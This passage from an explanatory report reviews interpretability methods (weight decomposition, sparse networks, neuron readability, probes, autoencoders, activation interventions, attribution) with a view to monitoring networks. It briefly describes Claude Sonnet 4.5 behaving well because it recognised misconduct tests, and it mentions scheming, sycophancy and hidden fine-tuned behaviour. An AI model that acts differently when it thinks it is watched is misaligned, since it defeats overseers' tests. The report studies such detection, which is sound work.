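| All pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces together account for nearly all of the model's performance. The short description keeps only the pieces that matter for each input. It raises cross-entropy slightly, but this is a bigger loss than it looks, because most of a language model's training goes into small late improvements.

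The gap is larger for worst-case removals. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predicted probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. A search for a damaging removal produced a divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of "unimportant" pieces can therefore change the predictions greatly. The researchers do not want complete robustness, because a determined search can exploit random interference between otherwise idle circuits. But they have not settled how much robustness is enough, which anyone relying on such a decomposition in a safety case would need to know.

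The main alternatives to VPD are transcoders, which are wider substitute layers that imitate the network's own layers while using few units at a time. When the researchers replaced the model's four blocks of hidden units, VPD increased the cross-entropy less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually train to reproduce each layer. VPD's advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective, although its performance depended less than that of transcoders on which objective the researchers used for evaluation.

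VPD has a clearer advantage in the number of parts. Transcoders given more capacity tend to divide a broad part into many narrow ones, so the size of the explanation depends on a setting the researcher chose. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts across an eightfold range of capacity. Its parts were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary transcoders in a test where a language model had to pick out the one passage on which a part did not matter. This result excludes importances below 0.1.

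#### Two circuits and an edit

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts of the model's weights behind this prediction. Six were enough to pass an easy test, which removed all the other parts together. Four carry information from "princess" to "lost" that the subject is female. The other two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely to follow.

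The six pieces are enough to produce "her", and even raise its probability to 0.895, but the model also uses many others, some of which suppress competing predictions. When the researchers chose the most damaging way to remove everything but the six, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that accounted for such removals kept 150 pieces, and the probability still fell to 0.443 in the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand all 150.

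In the second case, the model must close a bracket. After "< u , v", it gives ">" a probability of 0.547, and the researchers' stricter search kept 158 pieces. Removing two of them from the full model lowered the probability to 0.046 and made other marks, such as a round bracket, more likely, so these two appear to select the angled kind. Removing the second layer's relevant attention pieces, which move information between positions in the text, lowered it to 0.015. Under the easy test, the same removal had almost no effect in the reduced circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have this weakness, because the people who found them never looked for worst-case removals.

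These circuits show which pieces influence which others, and how strongly. They do not give the formula that turns one piece's output into another's input, so nobody could compute the model's prediction from the diagram alone.

The researchers also edited the model by hand, redirecting the output of a piece that matters on the first character of emoticons so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but it disturbed unrelated text more. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, since the model happened to have pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons. The edit is still useful evidence because it tests a prediction about what a piece does,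 rather than relying on a label that sounds right.

### Larger models and narrower targets

VPD needs a great deal of computing, and two later methods need less because they place weaker requirements on the decomposition. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) introduces activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which ties each weight piece to one pattern in the network's activations and switches the piece on only when that pattern is present. ASPD also trains each decomposition to reproduce the output of the weight matrix itself, so the learning signal does not have to pass back through all the later layers.

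Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to one matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B, an open-weight language model with about eight billion parameters. On one matrix of the smaller Gemma-2-2B, a language model asked to pick the odd passage out of five was right 62% of the time for ASPD's pieces and 20% of the time for VPD's, which is no better than guessing. VPD's low score may partly reflect the difficulty of tuning it for a deeper model. When the researchers added their local training signal to VPD, its pieces became more interpretable, but still less so than ASPD's.

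ASPD achieves this by dropping VPD's requirements that the pieces sum to the original weights and that they survive arbitrary removals of the others. Cao and colleagues left these requirements out because they had mixed or negative effects in tests. Dropping them makes the pieces easier to read but gives less assurance that the network actually divides its work this way. Decomposing one matrix of an eight-billion-parameter model also leaves most of the model undecomposed.

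Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, keep the worst-case test but break into small pieces only what the network uses on chosen inputs. Everything else in each matrix goes into a catch-all piece. On the chosen inputs, the procedure removes whatever amounts of the catch-all do the most damage, so the small pieces have to reproduce the output without it. The catch-all stays in place on all other text.

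They tested this on the same four-layer model, targeting CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. They recovered 1,638 pieces using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. A model built from these pieces alone behaved much like the original on CSS but performed badly on every other language they tried.

Vigouroux and Sharkey studied two memorised completions from Python code in a 12-layer model, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They could erase either one with almost no effect on other text. When they swapped the write directions of matching pieces, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The pieces were never optimised for this swap, so its success is better evidence than a good reconstruction score. The researchers concede that short memorised phrases are easy targets.

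Targeted recovery does not explain the catch-all. If the network has two redundant ways of doing a task, one may end up in the catch-all unnoticed. The recovered pieces also depend on the choice of inputs and are not identical to those of a full decomposition.

Full decompositions can differ between runs. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran VPD twice on the same model from different random starting points and matched each piece from one run to the most similar piece from the other. They report that the matches had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction. Two targeted runs on the Python phrases agreed strongly. Some differences between runs may be harmless, but an engineer should repeat a decomposition before treating any piece as a fact about the network.

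### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI train a network that is easier to follow instead of untangling a finished one. After each training update, their procedure keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each hidden unit then has only a few connections, which a person can trace.

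To find the circuit for a task, the researchers remove units from the trained model by fixing each one's activation at its average, then look for the smallest set of remaining units that still performs the task to a given standard. Their tasks come from Python code. In one, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One hidden unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies the second unit's information to the end of the text. Across the tasks, circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted text equally well.

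For a model of a given size, having fewer non-zero weights makes its predictions worse. A larger sparse model can make up for this, but it needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Even in these models, most individual weights did not receive a robust short description in the single-weight test.

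The evidence for their circuits also comes from removing everything else at once, the easy test that misled Bushnaq and colleagues in the princess example. The problem may be smaller in a sparse network, which has fewer alternative routes for a hidden contribution to pass through, but only a search for worst-case removals would show whether it is.

An operator who adopts a sparse network gets an explanation of the network actually in use, but an operator who already has a dense network would have to replace it first. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models with links to an existing dense model so that the sparse models could help explain the dense one, but they describe those results as preliminary.

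### Are the neurons readable already?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that an ordinary network mostly does not need the untangling or replacement that both approaches assume it does. Cammarata also works at Goodfire, and earlier helped establish the view he now rejects. If he is right, a hidden unit, or neuron, is already a usable part. Its incoming weights determine what it reads and its outgoing weights determine what it writes, much like the V and U of a VPD piece.

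The essay begins with InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign of superposition. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. He blames the apparent disorder in the network's late layers on its architecture and weak tools. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, he judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than the neurons shared by unrelated things that he had expected.

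Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, counting high and low activations separately. He argues that much of what looked arbitrary grew out of a neuron's original job. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He warns that such percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one considers a single job.

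*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, includes replies from three sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. His team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical goals, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that the importance of combinations of neurons remains an open question.

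Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because researchers can know what individual neurons respond to without knowing how millions of them together produce an answer.

The following month, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger open-weight model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers on each run raised the model's loss by 2.9%, so most of the neurons' influence comes from their strongest activations. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test because most random text has nothing to do with the description. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its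 description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such replacements could undo.

Independent support came from the Anthropic Fellows programme. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires on a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the Gospel of John. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Individual facts were still spread over many neurons, so changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons.

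These results make the hunch objection weaker than it was in October, at least for single neurons in open-weight models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that it is unknown whether they extend to the leading companies' own models, because the architectures of those models are not public. Goodfire also has a commercial stake in whether they do. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

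### From language models to monitoring

None of these studies explains the alarms of a deployed network that monitors engines, patients or plants. Shone and Dunlap (2026) come closest to a monitoring use in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they used a language model's own neurons to detect harmful text. They chose the neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, without further training. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour that fine-tuning had put into a model. The experiments used open-weight models, and a neuron that detects harmful text well does not by itself explain why the model gave a particular answer.

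Many engine networks are far smaller than the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, so size need not prevent anyone from trying VPD on them. The method would need a different measure of damage, such as the change in predicted cycles. Simulated engines would also allow a check that ordinary text does not. An engineer could simulate a fault in the fan rather than the compressor and see whether a piece that seemed to track compressor wear was inactive.

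Naming the pieces would be harder. A person can often see what twenty passages of text have in common, but twenty recordings from 21 sensors may show no recognisable pattern. Rare faults are also a problem, because VPD uses the data it is given to learn which pieces can be removed. A piece that makes no difference on thousands of healthy engines could determine the prediction for a fault missing from those data. Targeted recovery could focus on the recordings that preceded one type of alarm, but for the rarest faults an operator might have only a few such recordings.

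## Reading the layers between input and output

Activations differ from one input to the next, so they seem a better place than the weights to look for the reason for a particular alarm. But most methods of reading a layer detect only what information it carries, and a layer can carry information the network never uses.

### Probes, autoencoders and examples

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a layer's activations once the network itself is finished. To find out whether a layer carries information about fan wear, an engineer would record its activations for engines with worn and sound fans, then fit a formula that tells the two groups apart. A linear probe uses

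q(z) = v · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, v the list of probe weights and b a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its probe weight and adding the results. A score above zero means "worn". The weights v belong to the probe, not the network. They define a direction in the layer, and moving the activations along it raises the score. A quicker way to find a direction is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activations of the sound engines from those of the worn ones.

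A probe finds only what someone thought to look for and could label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to copy a layer's activations through a much wider hidden layer, in which only a few units may be active at once:

f = TopK(W₁z + b₁)

ẑ = W₂f + b₂

Training minimizes the squared difference between the activations z and the copy ẑ. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Other versions instead add a penalty on the total activity in f. Researchers call each unit of this hidden layer a feature. Each feature has a fixed direction, its column of W₂, and a value that changes with the input and sets how much of that direction is added to the copy. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used 64 features for every activation and allowed 32 to be active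 at a time, so a layer of 100 numbers would have 6,400 features. In the earlier example of three faults that share two numbers, an ideal autoencoder would have one feature per fault and would represent the pair (−1, 1.74) as fault B at a strength of 2.

Someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. For image networks, researchers can also use feature visualisation, which generates a picture by adjusting its pixels until the feature responds as strongly as possible.

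The examples that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading about its role. A post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features of a language model that both activate on the word "green" when someone asks for the colour of grass. Their strongest examples look alike, but suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature turned out to concern the numerical codes for colours in software. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

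The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked a language model to rank them. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5. With the strongest examples alone, the model scored 0.457, only slightly better than guessing. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups make a small test.

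### Attention weights are activations

Many networks that read sequences contain attention layers, which set how much each position draws on every other position. People often take "attention weights" for trained weights because of the name. The trained weights are two tables, W_Q and W_K. For each input x, the layer computes a query q = W_Q x and a key k = W_K x at every position. The attention of position i to position j is then

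a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of a key and the sum runs over all positions. The tables stay fixed after training, but the network computes each a_ij afresh. A network that reads an engine's last 30 cycles might give cycle 28 an attention of 0.6 for one engine and 0.1 for the next.

Attention has to be tested on the network concerned before it is offered as an explanation, even though it is part of the computation and its values add up to one. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention in text classifiers often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that they could substitute very different attention values with almost no change in the prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the substituted values were detached from the rest of the model,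 which might never have produced them, and that a second adequate explanation does not make the first one false. Neither paper showed that attention is always or never faithful.

Some networks are designed so that their attention serves as the explanation. *LAYA* (Vessio, 2025) adds an output stage to image classifiers that combines all the layers as Σ α_i(x) g_i(h_i), where h_i is a layer's activations, g_i converts them to a common format and α_i(x) is the attention that the layer receives for that image. An older design, ScalarMix, uses the same sum with trained coefficients that are identical for every image. Vessio reports that the α values closely reflect what each layer contributes, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, because the contribution also depends on g_i(h_i). For example, a layer with an attention of 0.9 and an unweighted effect of 0.1 on the output contributes 0.09, which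 is less than the 0.5 from a layer with an attention of 0.1 and an unweighted effect of 5.

### Present in a layer but not used

Suppose the last layer of an engine network has two activations, z₁ and z₂. z₁ rises with compressor wear, z₂ rises with air temperature, and the network predicts 110 − 40z₁ cycles. A probe with weights of 0 on z₁ and 1 on z₂ reads the air temperature perfectly, but the temperature has no effect on the prediction.

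*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes expression, which is how much of a concept the activations or outputs contain, from reliance, which is how far the output depends on the concept. For example, a program that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without basing its score on it. For a linear output w · z + b, the reliance on a concept with direction v is zero exactly when w · v = 0. In the engine example, w is (−40, 0) and v is (0, 1), so the reliance is zero.

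The Goodfire team demonstrated the difference with photographs of birds. They trained an image network, DINOv2, to tell land birds from water birds on 2,066 pictures in which every land bird stood on land and every water bird on water. The network could therefore get the label from either the bird or the background. The test pictures showed each kind of bird on both backgrounds. After ordinary training, accuracy in the worst of the four combinations was 51.6%. When the team added a training penalty for the output's reliance on the background direction, that accuracy rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. With three forms, the original background probe still worked almost perfectly, so those networks still contained the background but had largely stopped using it. The most accurate forms appear to have removed the background from the layer as well.

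The chest X-ray case is closer to monitoring. Doctors usually treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain and miss untreated patients. Fel and colleagues used 1,152 training images, half with a collapsed lung and a drain and half with neither. The ordinary classifier scored 33.3% in its worst group, against 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. Penalising reliance on the drain closed most of that gap, though each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's score by four percentage points. The penalised and ordinary classifiers differed only in their output stage, which received identical activations from the same frozen network. A probe for drains in those activations would therefore have given the same result for both classifiers.

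A probe can also miss information that the network uses. Suppose a water background produces the pair (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a land background produces (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both backgrounds average (0, 0), and no linear probe can separate them, but multiplying the two numbers does. Fel and colleagues observed a real case in the bird network. After they used a standard method to erase the background from one layer, a refitted linear probe scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and within two layers linear probes could detect the background again.

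A probe fitted for accuracy may give weight to suppressors, like the air sensor in the earlier example, so its direction may differ from the one along which the concept changes the layer. Worst-group accuracy on the birds was about 90% when the penalty used the difference of means and about 80% when it used a fitted probe.

### Testing use by changing activations

Researchers test whether a network uses the information in a layer by changing the layer's activations and checking how the output changes. They can set some activations to zero or to their average, or replace them with the values that the same units take on another input.

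In a well-known demonstration from Cammarata's essay on readable neurons, a language model has to name the character who killed the father of the hero of *The Lion King*. Removing 18 specific neurons changes its answer from "Scar" to "Simba", the hero, whereas removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined how much such a result establishes, using smaller models and different neurons.

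Yavuz tested a small model that chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made no difference. But giving the selected neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions changed almost nothing, which suggests they did not carry the answer. Their typical activation was about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.1 between questions, so zeroing them removed a nearly constant number that the rest of the network needed. Similarly, unplugging a sensor can upset an engine's controller even if that sensor has shown the same reading on every flight.

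Swapping can also mislead. In a second study, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the harder question about the killer, and did the same for other two-step questions. The models then began their answer with the intermediate step in 26 of 32 cases, and never did so when random neurons were used. But values from an unrelated two-step question also cut the preference for the right answer, typically by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect was disruption that any foreign values would cause. The study covered only three models and at most 11 questions for each, but it shows that comparing with random neurons is not enough. Yavuz recommends also swapping in values from other inputs.

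Removing parts of a network one at a time can miss parts that matter. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2, an older language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". They identified three connections between its components that matter for choosing "Mary". Cutting any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. In other cases, later layers make up for a missing part, which researchers call self-repair.

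### Controls with random labels and random networks

Researchers also test these methods where there is nothing to find, because a method that finds meaning everywhere can't explain a model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label and trained probes to predict the labels from a language model's activations. Probes with a hidden layer learned the random labels nearly as well as real parts of speech, so their high accuracy came largely from what the probes themselves learned. Linear probes did much worse on the random labels, so their success on parts of speech is better evidence of what the layer encodes.

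A linear direction can still be hard to interpret outside the data that produced it. Fel and colleagues built a probe for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, that separated sycophantic replies from others with a score of 0.981. But on the text used to train the model further, the words that most strongly activated the probe looked like those that activated a random direction, possibly because this text contained little sycophancy. A language model that checked it flagged fewer than 1% of the replies as sycophantic.

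Heap and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders by replacing all the weights of trained language models with random numbers of similar size, then training autoencoders on the activations. A language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge which words in new passages activated the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random networks. The random networks' features seemed almost as easy to describe as the trained networks' features, even though most of the random networks had learned nothing.

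The likely reason is that ordinary text already has structure, and a random network preserves much of it. A feature that fires on a single word is easy to describe whether or not the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues did find that features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in random networks responded to only one or a few. They also cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The control can therefore distinguish trained networks from random ones, and running it on an engine network before anyone names its features would take few resources.

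Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They compared fully trained autoencoders with ones whose feature directions or activation patterns they had constrained to random values.

| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| How easily the features can be described | 0.87 | 0.90 |
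| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's output as intended | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

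### One network, many circuits

If two different circuits can each perform a network's task, an engineer who finds one has not found the only explanation.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units and learned XOR, a rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An alarm that sounds when two sensors disagree would follow the same rule. XOR has several logical forms, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", which give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

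In this one network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the rule perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total, and most of these were incompatible with one another. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number of interpretations but did not solve the problem.

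Chen and colleagues found that GPT-2, a large network, also contains different circuits for the same task. They searched for a circuit that picks the right name, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the network's total. Both were right 100% of the time, yet they shared only 96 connections, close to the overlap expected by chance. Twenty such circuits had 11 connections in common. With another search method, changing only the names in the sentences produced a different circuit.

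*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how four language models, including GPT-2, distinguish living from lifeless things. Corrupting the 20 most important connections removed more than 90% of the measured performance in all four, which suggests that the models need a compact core. This contrasts with the previous finding, but the two are compatible because a small group of connections can be necessary together while each member is replaceable, as with the three connections in GPT-2. A group can also be necessary without being a complete explanation, because many different circuits may pass through it.

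Chen and colleagues believe their circuits are active at the same time in normal operation. But their main test switched off everything outside the circuit being tested, so it directly shows only that each circuit can do the task alone, not how much each contributes when the whole network is running.

The number of alternative explanations also seems to depend on how close the decision is. In Yavuz's two-step questions, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each reverse the model's preference in 13 of the 15 cases where it was less sure, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more sure. Yavuz chose the cutoff between these groups of cases after seeing some of the data, so the result is tentative. If the pattern holds for alarms, explanations would be least likely to be unique near the alarm threshold, where operators are most likely to ask for them.

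Méloux and colleagues discuss whether a circuit explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of mechanics that are based on different quantities but predict the same motions, and a circuit may likewise be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. That is enough for an engineer who wants to stop false alarms, but not for one who has to state the reason for an alarm, if one circuit runs through exhaust temperature and another through fuel flow.

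### Why DeepMind's team changed direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave several reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* for moving from trying to reverse-engineer networks almost completely to working on specific safety problems with measurable results. Superposition remained an obstacle, and sparse autoencoders still left large errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Self-repair made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Networks designed to be readable showed no sign of becoming efficient enough for the most capable models.

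The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reproduced activations, and concluded that this measure had taught it little. It had expected classifiers built from a few features to hold up better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Nanda (2025) concludes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simple probes and directions work better when researchers already know which concept they want. The X-ray study supports the first point. A language model reviewing the autoencoder's features without any labels for drains picked out the drains, along with ECG leads, printed text and image borders.

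The DeepMind team's favourite example involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that behaved perfectly in Anthropic's tests for misconduct because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between one pair of prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, which did not require understanding the whole model. Misconduct then appeared in roughly 8% of cases. The DeepMind team notes that the subtraction might itself have induced some of the misconduct, but thinks this unlikely.

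Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025). He argues that some questions, such as whether a model is scheming, are hard to settle by watching its behaviour, and that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning. He also sees measurable progress. A 2022 circuit for choosing between names had over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. His team's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models built for the purpose. Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised, which he takes as a reason to keep improving. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet".

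Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* also points out that researchers can record every weight and activation in a network. They could do this for the XOR network too, yet it still had thousands of incompatible interpretations.

A reader of Gao's essay raised the hardest objection, arguing that answering a question about a network with certainty requires accounting for the whole network, because hidden structure anywhere in it could overturn the answer. If an engineer needs to know that an engine network ignores engine age, finding a circuit that responds to compressor wear is not enough, because another circuit could respond to age.

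## Attributing a prediction to its inputs

Attribution methods start from the output of the whole network, unlike a search for circuits. They give each input a score for its contribution to one prediction. An engineer would see a list of sensors with their scores, and a doctor usually sees the scores as a heat map over a scan.

Almost every method requires a choice that affects the scores, and many users never notice it because their software makes it for them. A small alarm shows what these choices do. Its two sensors read 0 in normal conditions and 1 when high, and the network computes

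y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

An output of 1 sounds the alarm, and one high reading is enough to produce it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network like this to compare attribution methods. Suppose both sensors are high and someone asks how much each contributed to the output.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

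The gradient of an input, ∂y/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay the same. With both sensors at 1, the expression 1 − x₁ − x₂ is −1. A small change to either sensor leaves the expression negative and the output at 1, so both gradients are 0. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which also gives 0 for both sensors.

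A gradient can miss an input's effect even when there is only one input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the unit is saturated, so its gradient is zero even though x is the only input and must have caused the output. Output probabilities flatten in a similar way near certainty, so their gradients can be smallest for the most confident alarms.

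Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to fix this. The user picks a baseline input x′, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the saturated unit with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. For the alarm, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the gradients drop to 0 halfway, so each sensor scores 0.5. The scores add up to the change in the output between the baseline and the input, a property called completeness.

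The result depends on the baseline. If sensor 1 usually reads 0.5 and the engineer uses (0.5, 0) as the baseline, the scores become 0.17 and 0.33. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the output is close to zero, such as a black image, but a network that predicts an engine's remaining life has no obvious equivalent. An input that equals its baseline always scores zero, so if the baseline is the usual readings, a sensor with a normal reading scores zero even if that reading led the network to predict a longer remaining life.

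The original paper argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind to treat interchangeable inputs equally. Other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives corrected sets of conditions that only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

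Bach and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back through the network, keeping the total the same in every layer. In the basic rule, unit k passes unit i in the layer below the amount

R(i←k) = R_k × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σ_h a_h w_hk

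Here R_k is the relevance of unit k, aᵢ is the activation of unit i, and wᵢₖ is the weight between them.

Many other rules keep the total constant, as Bach and colleagues point out, so the user has to choose one. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 2 receives 3 from one sensor and −1 from another. The basic rule gives the sensors 3 and −1. A rule that counts only positive contributions gives them 2 and 0, and a common rule that doubles the positive share and subtracts the negative one gives them 4 and −2. The second sensor looks irrelevant under the positive-only rule and like evidence against the output under the other two.

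*On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) lists several rules whose parameters users can set. Some users also mix rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies one rule to the final classification layer of a network that classifies tissue images and another to its convolutional layers.

For the alarm, the basic rule gives 0 and 0, because the hidden unit has an activation of zero and receives no relevance to pass on. But an engineer could build the same alarm as

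y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

For readings of zero or above, this network gives the same outputs as the first. Its hidden units have activations of 2 and 1, so they receive relevances of 2 and −1. Each unit splits its relevance equally between the sensors, which end up with 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the difference in attributions a defect, because two networks that compute the same function should receive the same attributions. Gradients and Integrated Gradients meet that requirement.

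LRP can also use a baseline that the user didn't choose. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that in ReLU networks the basic rule behaves much like multiplying the gradient by the input, which implicitly compares every input with zero. Shrikumar and colleagues designed an alternative, DeepLIFT, that passes back differences from a reference the user chooses. With a reference of (0, 0), it attributes 0.5 to each of the alarm's sensors.

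### Grad-CAM and areas the network cannot use

Grad-CAM is a popular method for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. Each filter produces a map of activations, B_v, showing where it responded. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the output over all the positions in a map to get a single coefficient, α_v, and then combines the maps:

heat map = max(0, Σ_v α_v B_v)

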